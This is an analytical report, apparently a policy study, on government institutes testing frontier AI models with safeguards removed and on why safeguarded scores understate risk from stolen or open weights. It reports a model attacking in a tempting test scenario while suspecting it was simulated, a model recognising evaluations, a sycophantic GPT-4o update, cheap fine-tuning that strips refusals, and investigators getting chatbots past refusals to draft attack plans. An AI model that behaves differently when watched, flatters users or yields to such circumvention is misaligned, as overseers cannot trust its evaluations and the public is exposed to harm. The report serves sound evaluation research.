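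For the same reason, 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often the public product would carry out such an attack. UK AISI made the scenario deliberately tempting, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour. The institute's main reservation was that Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. OpenAI says the model often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

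UK AISI also placed Astra in a simulated AI company and had it help with safety research. The institute found no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals.

### The cyber range results of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without login details or instructions on how to do it.

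GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

News reports differ on what was missing from the tested versions. Help Net Security says only that the models' safeguards were off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* mentions only cyber safeguards. In Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI explains that the models lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks found in the public versions. The narrower description is probably right, since it would be odd to mention only cyber safeguards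 if OpenAI had removed the others too. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI only switched off classifiers or also supplied weights with less refusal training.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber help. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when the institute published its results, and both the institute and OpenAI made clear that the tested version was less protected than the public one.

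The test also favoured the attacker in ways other than the missing safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. No security team was watching the network either. However, the institute thought the models were probably more capable than its published results showed, and that larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

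### The record side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the source in the last column doesn't give the detail where it describes the test, though the detail may appear elsewhere. Dates are testing dates if the source gives them, and publication dates otherwise.

| Model | Date | Institute | Version supplied | Safeguards off | Length of access | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
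| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | November 2024 | Both | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | AISI |
| o1 | December 2024 | Both | Early pre-release version | At least one, not named | "Limited period" | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Claude models, including Opus 4 and 4.1 | Year to September 2025 | Both, described together | Range from unprotected to fully safeguarded, plus helpful-only variants; not matched to models | Varied, not itemised | Not stated for any version | Anthropic |
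| ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | May to August 2025 | UK AISI | Helpful-only variants and safeguard prototypes | "Certain guardrails", some mitigations, account bans | Not stated for any version | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
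| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot | Not stated | Not stated | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | UK AISI | Pre-deployment version, later a newer checkpoint | Not stated | Not stated | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The Decoder |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | AISI |
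| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | Cyber classifiers | Not stated | AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra (behaviour) | September 2026 | UK AISI | Pre-release version | Cyber classifiers | Not stated | Help Net Security |
| GPT-6 Astra (cyber range) | December 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | Cyber safeguards | Not stated | Infosecurity Magazine |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | UK AISI | Pre-release version | Cyber safeguards | Not stated | Infosecurity Magazine, TRT Haber |

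Only two rows mention helpful-only models. Both are from 2025 and rely on the developer's account. From July 2026 the descriptions are about cyber classifiers or cyber safeguards. UK AISI's needs may have changed, because classifiers had by then become a major obstacle to cyber testing. The difference may also just reflect which results the institute chose to publish. Refusals interfere most with tests of biological abilities, and the o1 summary shows that UK AISI doesn't always publish its findings in that field.

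CAISI doesn't appear in any row after July 2025. In May 2026, NIST said that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards, which suggests that such testing continued, but NIST didn't name a developer or a model, so the table has no row for it.

The column for length of access has the fewest entries, and the gaps can't be filled in from running times. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 11 runs of that length would take nearly three weeks one after another, but UK AISI could have run them all at once and finished in a few days.

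## What is known about Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that government testers used versions of their models with safeguards removed. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta, the evidence comes mainly from a government announcement, a non-profit's questionnaire, and the companies' own posts and reports.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before a model's release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. NIST said the agreements support testing in classified settings and that evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. CAISI gets regular feedback from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies.

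NIST wrote in the same announcement that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". "Developers" means at least two companies, but NIST didn't name them, their models or the safeguards. "Frequently" could mean half of CAISI's evaluations or nearly all of them.

The statement is weaker evidence about the three new partners because NIST was describing an existing practice on the day it announced their agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had had agreements since August 2024, and regular deliveries from those two companies alone would make the statement true. Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI may also have supplied such models before May 2026, but the announcement does not establish that any of them did.

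NIST says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it hasn't said how many of them used a version with reduced safeguards.

Some press coverage left out the qualification. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that AI labs provide versions with reduced guardrails, under a headline about five major labs, so a reader could easily conclude that all five do. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* says CAISI "will study" models with reduced or removed safeguards, but NIST had described this as past practice and hadn't announced it as a plan for the new partners.

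### The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sends AI companies a questionnaire and publishes their answers. It asks whether the company commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model for dangerous abilities before release. A company that answers yes then selects the highest level of access that any of those testers had. The options include:

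- the ordinary service with its filters on;
- the same service with safety filters off;
- a "helpful-only" or base model, with no filters;
- a way to fine-tune the model without safety checks;
- direct access to the model's weights or internal calculations.

The answers have two weaknesses as evidence about governments. A company with eight testers reports only the highest level that any of them had, so readers can't tell which tester had it. The third option also combines helpful-only models with base models, which are much harder to test.

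The table gives the answers from the editions of July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), December 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No response | Gemini 2.5 Pro: filters off; three testers named | Gemini 3.1 Pro: filters off; same three testers named |
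| xAI | No outside testing commissioned | Grok 4: helpful-only or base model; testers not named | No response |
| Meta | No response | No response | Muse Spark: helpful-only or base model; eight testers named |
| Microsoft | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the named testers is a government body. This omission is slightly more significant because the questionnaire gives "UK AISI: cyber-offense, bio-risk" as an example answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both named government institutes in 2026. OpenAI's answer lists CAISI, the American institute, among those that tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities, which adds a recent test to CAISI's sparse public record.

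### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testers had access to Gemini 3.1 Pro "without inference time mitigations relevant to their specific domain". These mitigations are safeguards that act while the model is running, such as classifiers. Google's statement covers only the safeguards relevant to each tester's domain, so a biology tester may have had the biology filters off while the cyber filters stayed on.

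The model probably also kept its refusal training, because Google could have selected the option for helpful-only models but chose the one below it. The institute's summary of how companies test their own models is consistent with this, since it lists helpful-only versions among the methods used by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but not by Google. Google may still have such a version but not have described it in the documents the institute consulted.

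Google named testers "including" Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, so there may have been others. Google at first published less about the testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the Future of Life Institute, that model's technical report described the outside testers as civil society and commercial organisations without naming any. In its December 2025 answer, Google promised to say more about outside testing and linked to a TIME article about 60 British lawmakers who had accused it of breaking an AI safety pledge.

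For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported more than three weeks of continuous access, but some testers continued after the launch, so part of that time may have come after release. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reported more than two weeks but no more than three, which is at most 15 working days. Charnock and colleagues favour a minimum of 20. Google also made what it called very minor fine-tuning changes between the version it tested and the one it released, and acknowledged that its model card summary hadn't mentioned them.

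All of this concerns tests that Google commissioned and a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that was already public when CAISI announced its new agreement. Meta had compared its own model with Gemini in a report dated 28 April 2026. Google's answers therefore don't show what CAISI has received under the agreement.

### Microsoft

In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with CAISI and UK AISI to test its most advanced models, assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety (*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*).

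As part of the work with CAISI, Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for provoking unexpected behaviour and finding ways to misuse a model. Microsoft compares this to checking that a car's airbags, seatbelts and brakes work in dangerous conditions. With UK AISI, Microsoft plans to study how to measure high-risk abilities and how well safeguards contain them, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations.

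Microsoft's post doesn't mention a version with safeguards removed. The plans cover both safeguards and high-risk abilities, so Microsoft may intend to supply versions with and without them, but it hasn't committed to either. Microsoft promised to share what it learns, but the post doesn't report a completed test or name a model that either institute has received.

Microsoft's AI Red Team was among the outside groups that examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before release.

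### xAI

xAI's answers changed sharply within a few months. In the survey that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, xAI answered that it had commissioned no independent testing before release. In December it reported that outside testers had used a helpful-only or base version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks. Of the companies that answered the question about length of access that year, xAI reported the longest period.

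xAI also told the Future of Life Institute that the tests had finished before most of its own staff could use the model, and that it had released the same version that went through its final safety tests. If so, the results wouldn't have the problem of an early snapshot that later improves. But xAI didn't name the testers or describe what they tested, and nobody outside can check the account with them. The institute's reviewers were apparently not satisfied, because they advised xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

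xAI didn't answer the 2026 questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute found no details of outside testing before release in the card for Grok 4.1, a later model, although it did find that xAI had used versions without safeguards in its own tests of dangerous abilities. A suitable version therefore existed inside the company by then. Whether xAI gave it to CAISI is unknown.

### Meta

Meta wasn't among the companies in the May 2026 announcement, and it isn't one of the five labs that The Decoder counts as having CAISI agreements. But it has published a good deal about its own testing since April 2026, when it released the safety report for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant.

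Meta told the Future of Life Institute that eight outside organisations had worked on Muse Spark. Apollo Research tested it for deception, for example, and Irregular tested its cyber skills, while SecureBio and Deloitte were among four that helped with biological risks. At least one of the eight had a helpful-only or base model. (The 2026 questionnaire reprints an old list of models with Llama 4 beside Meta's name, but the institute's grading sheet assigns these answers to Muse Spark.)

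In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta concluded that Muse Spark probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology before safeguards. It released the model only after adding protections that it judged sufficient. Meta also published a finding from Apollo Research that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen.

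Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the version released in July and defines three configurations. "Muse Spark 1.1 System" is the product with all its safeguards. "Muse Spark 1.1" is the model without the protections around it. "Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful" hasn't gone through refusal training. Meta calls the plain model "unmitigated", although by these definitions it can still refuse requests. Meta used the Helpful version where refusals might lower the score.

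Meta's comparisons with competitors also show how safeguards can hinder a tester who has no version of the model without them. Meta tested rival models through the interfaces ordinary customers use, and left out Claude's results on chemistry and biology because Claude refused so many of the questions. A government institute with only the public version of Claude would have the same difficulty.

Before the July launch, Meta gave Muse Spark 1.1 to "a small set of external users". Meta doesn't identify them in its description of this early release, so they could have been business customers, private testers or government staff.

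### Open-weight models

A government test before release is especially valuable for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Meta's Llama 4 is open-weight, but its later Muse Spark is available only through Meta's own products and an interface for programmers. Meta didn't answer either of the 2025 questionnaires, and the Future of Life Institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for outside testing of Llama 4 before release. That entry describes what Meta had made public, so CAISI or UK AISI could still have tested the model privately. NIST didn't break down its total of 40 evaluations, which might include open-weight models from Meta or other American developers.

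Once a model's weights are public, an institute can test it without the developer's cooperation. Nextgov/FCW reported that CAISI had examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and found that it fell short of what is expected of a leading model in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. CAISI could download the weights, but its findings came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

The clearest account of a government-linked body testing an open-weight developer's model before release comes from Z.ai, in China. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to the country's industry ministry, had tested GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues". Z.ai listed no other outside tester, and reported helpful-only or base-model access with no limit on requests. In the 2026 questionnaire, which covered GLM-5, Z.ai said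 it had commissioned no outside testing.

### How much the four companies disclose

Of the four American companies, Meta gives the fullest description of its test versions and private testers, but it doesn't mention a government institute in its survey answers. Microsoft has described its plans with CAISI and UK AISI, but not which model versions they will receive. Google DeepMind named some private testers and the kind of safeguard it removed for them. xAI reported the most generous access in 2025, but it didn't name the testers and didn't take part in the survey the following year. In their survey answers and Microsoft's post, none of the four identifies a model that CAISI or UK AISI received with safeguards removed.

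Such access might not appear in public for ordinary reasons. Tests in classified settings may produce results that nobody can publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave certain tests by CAISI and UK AISI as examples. The questionnaire also asks about organisations that a company "commissioned", so a company might not count a government institute that tests its models under an agreement.

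But these reasons don't make it likely that the institutes had access to models without safeguards. A company can sign a testing agreement and supply only the public version, or a version with one filter turned off but its refusal training intact.

A missing disclosure is not evidence that a company refused testing. The only public account of xAI's five weeks of helpful-only testing is the company's answer to a voluntary questionnaire. If xAI had skipped the December 2025 edition, as it skipped the next one, the latest available information would have been its July answer that it had commissioned no outside testing.

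## Why testing only the safeguarded model understates the risk from stolen or released weights

If an institute receives only the version that customers use, its scores show what an ordinary customer can get from the model. They are a poor guide to what someone with a copy of the weights could do. The argument has four premises:

1. A test of the safeguarded version measures what the model can do, minus whatever the safeguards block.
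2. Classifiers and account enforcement run in the developer's service, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them.
3. Refusal training is part of the weights, but whoever holds them can remove it at small cost.
4. Someone outside the company may get the weights, because the developer releases them or a thief copies them.

If all four hold, the safeguarded score is not an upper limit on what someone with the weights can do. That person isn't necessarily dangerous, because a weak model is still weak without its safeguards.

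### A worked example

Suppose an institute gives a model 100 hazardous tasks. The model is able to solve 60 of them, but it refuses 50 of the 100. If the refusals are unrelated to which tasks it can solve, they remove half of the 60 successes and the model scores 30.

Refusals might be spread less evenly across the tasks. The model would solve at most 50 tasks, if it refused the 40 it would have failed anyway and 10 it could have solved. It would solve only 10 if all 50 refusals were on tasks it could have solved.

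Suppose the institute treats a score of 55 or more as cause for concern. The safeguarded model passes in every case, because it can't score more than 50. Without refusals, the same model solves 60 tasks and fails. Lowering the threshold to 10 would flag the safeguarded model, but it would also flag a model that refuses nothing and can solve only 10 tasks.

If the institute publishes the number of refusals, readers can work out a range for the model's ability. The model might have solved any of the tasks it refused, so its ability lies between its score and its score plus the refusals. With a score of 30 and 50 refusals, its ability could be anywhere from 30 to 80, and the threshold is in the middle of that range.

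Some evaluators exclude refused questions when they calculate the score, as SecureBio did for GPT-6 Astra. In this case, that would give 30 successes in 50 attempts, or 60%, which is correct only because the refusals were unrelated to ability. In the other two cases, the same correction would give 100% and 20%.

The gap almost disappears in a capture-the-flag test, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. Suppose the model can solve 60 of 100 such challenges and refuses only 2. It then scores between 58 and 60, over the threshold either way, so a helpful-only version would add almost nothing.

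### How much refusals hide in real tests

OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave the larger model long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and a version that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored higher than the experts.

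In the cyber tests, the released gpt-oss never refused. OpenAI's o3, the stronger closed model used for comparison, refused 0.7% of the time, so the researchers used its ordinary version. For the biology comparison, they used a helpful-only version of o3.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between developers' models. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators, some of them from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, a competitor, found Kimi about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in fields with both harmful and legitimate uses, but it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. A test that counted refusals as failures would make Kimi look much more capable than the other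 two, even though someone who had the weights of all three and removed the refusals would find them about equally useful.

A sceptic could reply that testers can avoid most refusals by choosing harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Wallace and colleagues' results partly support this, because only one of their four main biology tests drew substantial refusals.

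This approach has become less reliable as safeguards have broadened. Refusals noticeably lowered GPT-6 Astra's score even on a test of correcting laboratory procedures, and Fable 5's newer classifiers cover biology and chemistry in general. Harmless substitutes also test steps separately, and a model that can correct a procedure may not be able to plan the whole project. Safeguarded models refuse the kind of question that would test this directly by asking for the whole project.

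For some models, testing the safeguarded version does give a good idea of the risk, because if a model hardly ever refuses, its score already includes most of what someone with the weights could get from it. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, after its launch as an online service on 16 July and before the planned release of its weights. According to Forkast, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop software exploits or carry out offensive operations.

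### Classifiers and account bans stay with the developer

A developer can publish its filters with an open-weight model, and honest users may want them. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such external tools "trivial" to disable. Anyone who has the model can run it without them. The developer also has no accounts to suspend, because it can't see who is using the copies.

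A tester who gave Anthropic's Fable 5 hacking tasks through the ordinary service would mostly have measured the weaker model that answers flagged requests. But a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, with only refusal training left as a safeguard.

The developer also loses the chance to correct a mistake. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, in the same way, and users were downloading it more than three million times a month.

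Someone who has only the weights loses parts of the service, such as the developer's web search and other tools, so a test of the full product could overstate what the weights alone can do. But outsiders can often build replacements. Wallace and colleagues included Perplexity Deep Research in their comparisons because it appeared to be DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model with web browsing added by another company.

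### Refusal training costs little to remove

Researchers have found for years that further training can undo a model's refusals, and recent work shows that this is still true of much larger models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites an earlier experiment that cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to roughly 1% for less than $200. It also reports that people have removed the refusals from large open-weight models within days of their release, and that researchers have removed them from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Nexairi Mentis puts the computing cost of the evaluators' fine-tuning experiment on Kimi K2.5 at less than $500.

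These prices cover only computing. A skilled engineer's time would cost more than the computing if the work took several days, but an attacker may not need an engineer. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models that people have already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and anyone can download one.

The commentary also describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that studies how terrorists use technology. It sent harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Two of the models were versions that someone had modified to remove their refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

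A model may comply with a request but give wrong instructions. According to the commentary, removing refusals can also damage a model's performance, especially in the largest models. If this reduced the ability of the model in the worked example by a sixth, it would solve 50 tasks and fall below the threshold. But Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while maintaining its score on graduate-level science questions. They had OpenAI's tools and expertise, so a less skilled attacker might damage the model's performance more. How closely a developer's helpful-only model resembles an attacker's version is a separate question.

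Testing only the safeguarded model seems to understate the risk more for larger models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has published software that measures the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that this difference often grows with size in Meta's Llama 3 models. A likely reason is that larger models contain more knowledge, which users can get once the models stop refusing.

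Researchers are working on training that is harder to undo. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can defeat any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found in November that existing protections typically fail against the range of changes a weight holder could make. If someone developed training that cost millions of dollars to undo, the third premise would fail for attackers with small budgets, and the safeguarded score would much better reflect what they could do with the model.

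### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to answer this question itself before it released gpt-oss, because it couldn't add a safeguard afterwards. Developers of open-weight models usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Playing this attacker, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests. They trained others further to be as good as possible at hacking, or at biology with the help of web browsing. OpenAI has never released the altered weights.

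In biology, the training made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more skilled. But the biology version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four main tests, by one point, and scored lower on the other three. OpenAI had classed o3 as below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In SecureBio's tests, the altered versions scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. They were worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

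The extra cyber training made little difference. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back a professional-level set for the final test. The model improved slightly on that set, but within the margin of error. They also tried five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Without hints, every model failed on all five.

Gpt-oss had no cyber refusals to remove. Browsing helped it make progress on a challenge only 4% of the time, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach. Other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching copies of software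 for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity even after this training. OpenAI then released both models.

The study is good evidence that a safeguarded score can be badly wrong, since the model scored zero with its safeguards and better than the experts without them. It's also evidence that a model can look much more dangerous without its safeguards and still be acceptable to its developer. But the company that wanted to release the model designed the tests and judged the results, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests with the same internal tools.

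Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some of the model's ability. Their training data were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model basic tools and tested a near-final version. The results are also old. OpenAI now classes GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability, so a 2025 model's failures on easy networks do not show what a thief would get today. The method is less dated, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends worst-case fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before any open-weight release.

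### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, removing the model's refusals gives an attacker much less. In the worked example, filtering might reduce the hazardous tasks the model can solve from 60 to 35. The model would then remain below the threshold of 55 even if an attacker removed every refusal.

The results so far are mixed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Their strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They reported that the filtered model with two further kinds of protection resisted tampering better than any earlier approach. According to Casper and colleagues, such filtering can greatly reduce what a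 model knows about biological risks, and it used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. It also discarded many harmless documents. (Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment.)

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially about biological weapons, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. Halving the text on a subject may be too weak a measure, because a model trained on half as much text can still learn most of what matters.

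Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. That approach would be hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. An attacker could also try to restore the missing material by training the model further or letting it search the web.

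Filtering therefore makes it less likely that a model scoring 30 with safeguards would score far higher without them, but only if the filtering worked. The low score alone can't show whether it did, because a model that knows the answer but refuses to give it gets the same mark as one that never learned it. The developer or the institute still has to test a version that doesn't refuse.

### How outsiders could get the weights

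The fourth premise needs little defence for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights on purpose. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after launching the model as a service.

The risk of theft is harder to assess. Brundage and colleagues include model theft among the risks that independent auditors should examine at leading AI companies. Charnock and colleagues warn that giving outside testers deeper access could create more opportunities to steal weights unless companies take precautions. These specialists consider theft a serious possibility, but their warnings aren't estimates of how likely it is. The public has little information about that likelihood because companies have good reasons to keep many security details confidential and, as Brundage and colleagues note, most outside assessments today rely on public information and products.

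The more likely theft is, the more weight a government should give to the unguarded score. If the weights were almost impossible to steal, an unguarded score of 60 would hardly ever matter in practice, and safeguarded results would be enough for most decisions about release. The unguarded score also helps determine how well the weights need protecting. Two models might both solve 30 tasks with safeguards, but without them one might solve 35 and the other 60. A developer that saw only the safeguarded scores would have no reason to guard the second model more carefully.

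#### Hardware and skill

Stolen weights are useless to someone without the hardware to run them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, so a person working alone at home couldn't run the full model.

This rules out many people who might misuse a model, but probably not those most likely to steal one. A group able to break into a leading AI company and copy terabytes of data unnoticed could probably rent or buy the chips as well. *Guardrails Under Test* calls size a "logistics barrier" and points out that only one holder has to overcome it. That holder could remove the model's refusals and offer it as an online service from a country that wouldn't stop it, and customers would need no hardware or skill of their own.

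#### Comparable models that are already public

A stolen or released model adds less danger if attackers can already download something just as good. OpenAI relied partly on this point when it released gpt-oss. On most biology tests, gpt-oss without browsing was at most slightly better than some existing open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given those models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. If so, gpt-oss added less danger than it appeared to.

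The same researchers saw a danger in relying on such comparisons. If each developer releases a model only slightly better than the last one, no single release looks important, but together they can raise the best public model to a dangerous level. Comparisons with public models therefore need to be used alongside a fixed limit.

The objection is also weaker for the leading closed models, the ones a thief would want. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail them by 6 to 12 months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that the gap has narrowed considerably, but the institutes still measured a large difference in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.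 At that time, the weights of a leading American model would have given an attacker considerably more capability than any model available to download.

Even when dangerous information is public, a model may make it easier to use. Tech Against Terrorism used software to run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found.

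### Getting past the safeguards without the weights

A safeguarded model's test score can mislead even if nobody steals or releases the model. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, released the results of a covert test of four publicly available AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four provided information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

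GAO ran the test in spring 2026 without telling the companies. According to MeriTalk (2026), investigators randomly assigned two services to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four services responded with some protective measures, such as refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these measures with what GAO called common techniques, which it didn't publish. They checked the resulting plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable.

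A simpler test could have given a much more reassuring result. If testers send each request once and count a refusal as a failure, a service that refuses at first gets a low score, even if rewording the request for an afternoon would get an answer. This qualifies the first premise, because a safeguarded score leaves out what the safeguards block from that particular tester, and a more persistent user may get more.

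Tech Against Terrorism's pilot measured a small part of this effect. Its testers kept the technical content of each request the same and changed only the stated reason for asking. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose, and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The testers asked each question only once and did not try to get around refusals, so a determined user would probably achieve higher rates.

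GAO's test has serious limits as a measure of danger. GAO tested each service once, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), so the results can't show how often such an attempt would succeed or which service is safest. The investigators also combined the services' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest.

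The plans also contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, mentions misplaced roads on one map and, in another plan, high walls that would have hidden the targets.

GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the services had assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. That claim is GAO's judgement, and GAO didn't test it by comparing the services with people using an ordinary search engine. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Anthropic raised the lack of a comparison, and GAO replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

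The services have changed since the spring. OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reran them on GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the newer model generally refused more and gave safer alternatives. GAO didn't verify this. Replaying old requests is also an easy test for a new model, because a real attacker would try something else after each refusal.

The test also raises doubts about account enforcement, which OpenAI had relied on in 2025 to catch people who kept trying to get around its classifiers. One of the four companies, which GAO didn't name, suspended an investigator's account only after the testing ended.

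GAO's results support harder safeguard evaluations as much as they support tests without safeguards. A patient attempt to break through the complete product would have exposed the same weakness without a helpful-only model. Testers would need a helpful-only model to find out how much more the model could have provided if every safeguard had failed. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason in August, explaining that safeguards are deliberately lowered in some outside cyber evaluations to measure a model's underlying capability.

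## What a test without safeguards can and cannot show

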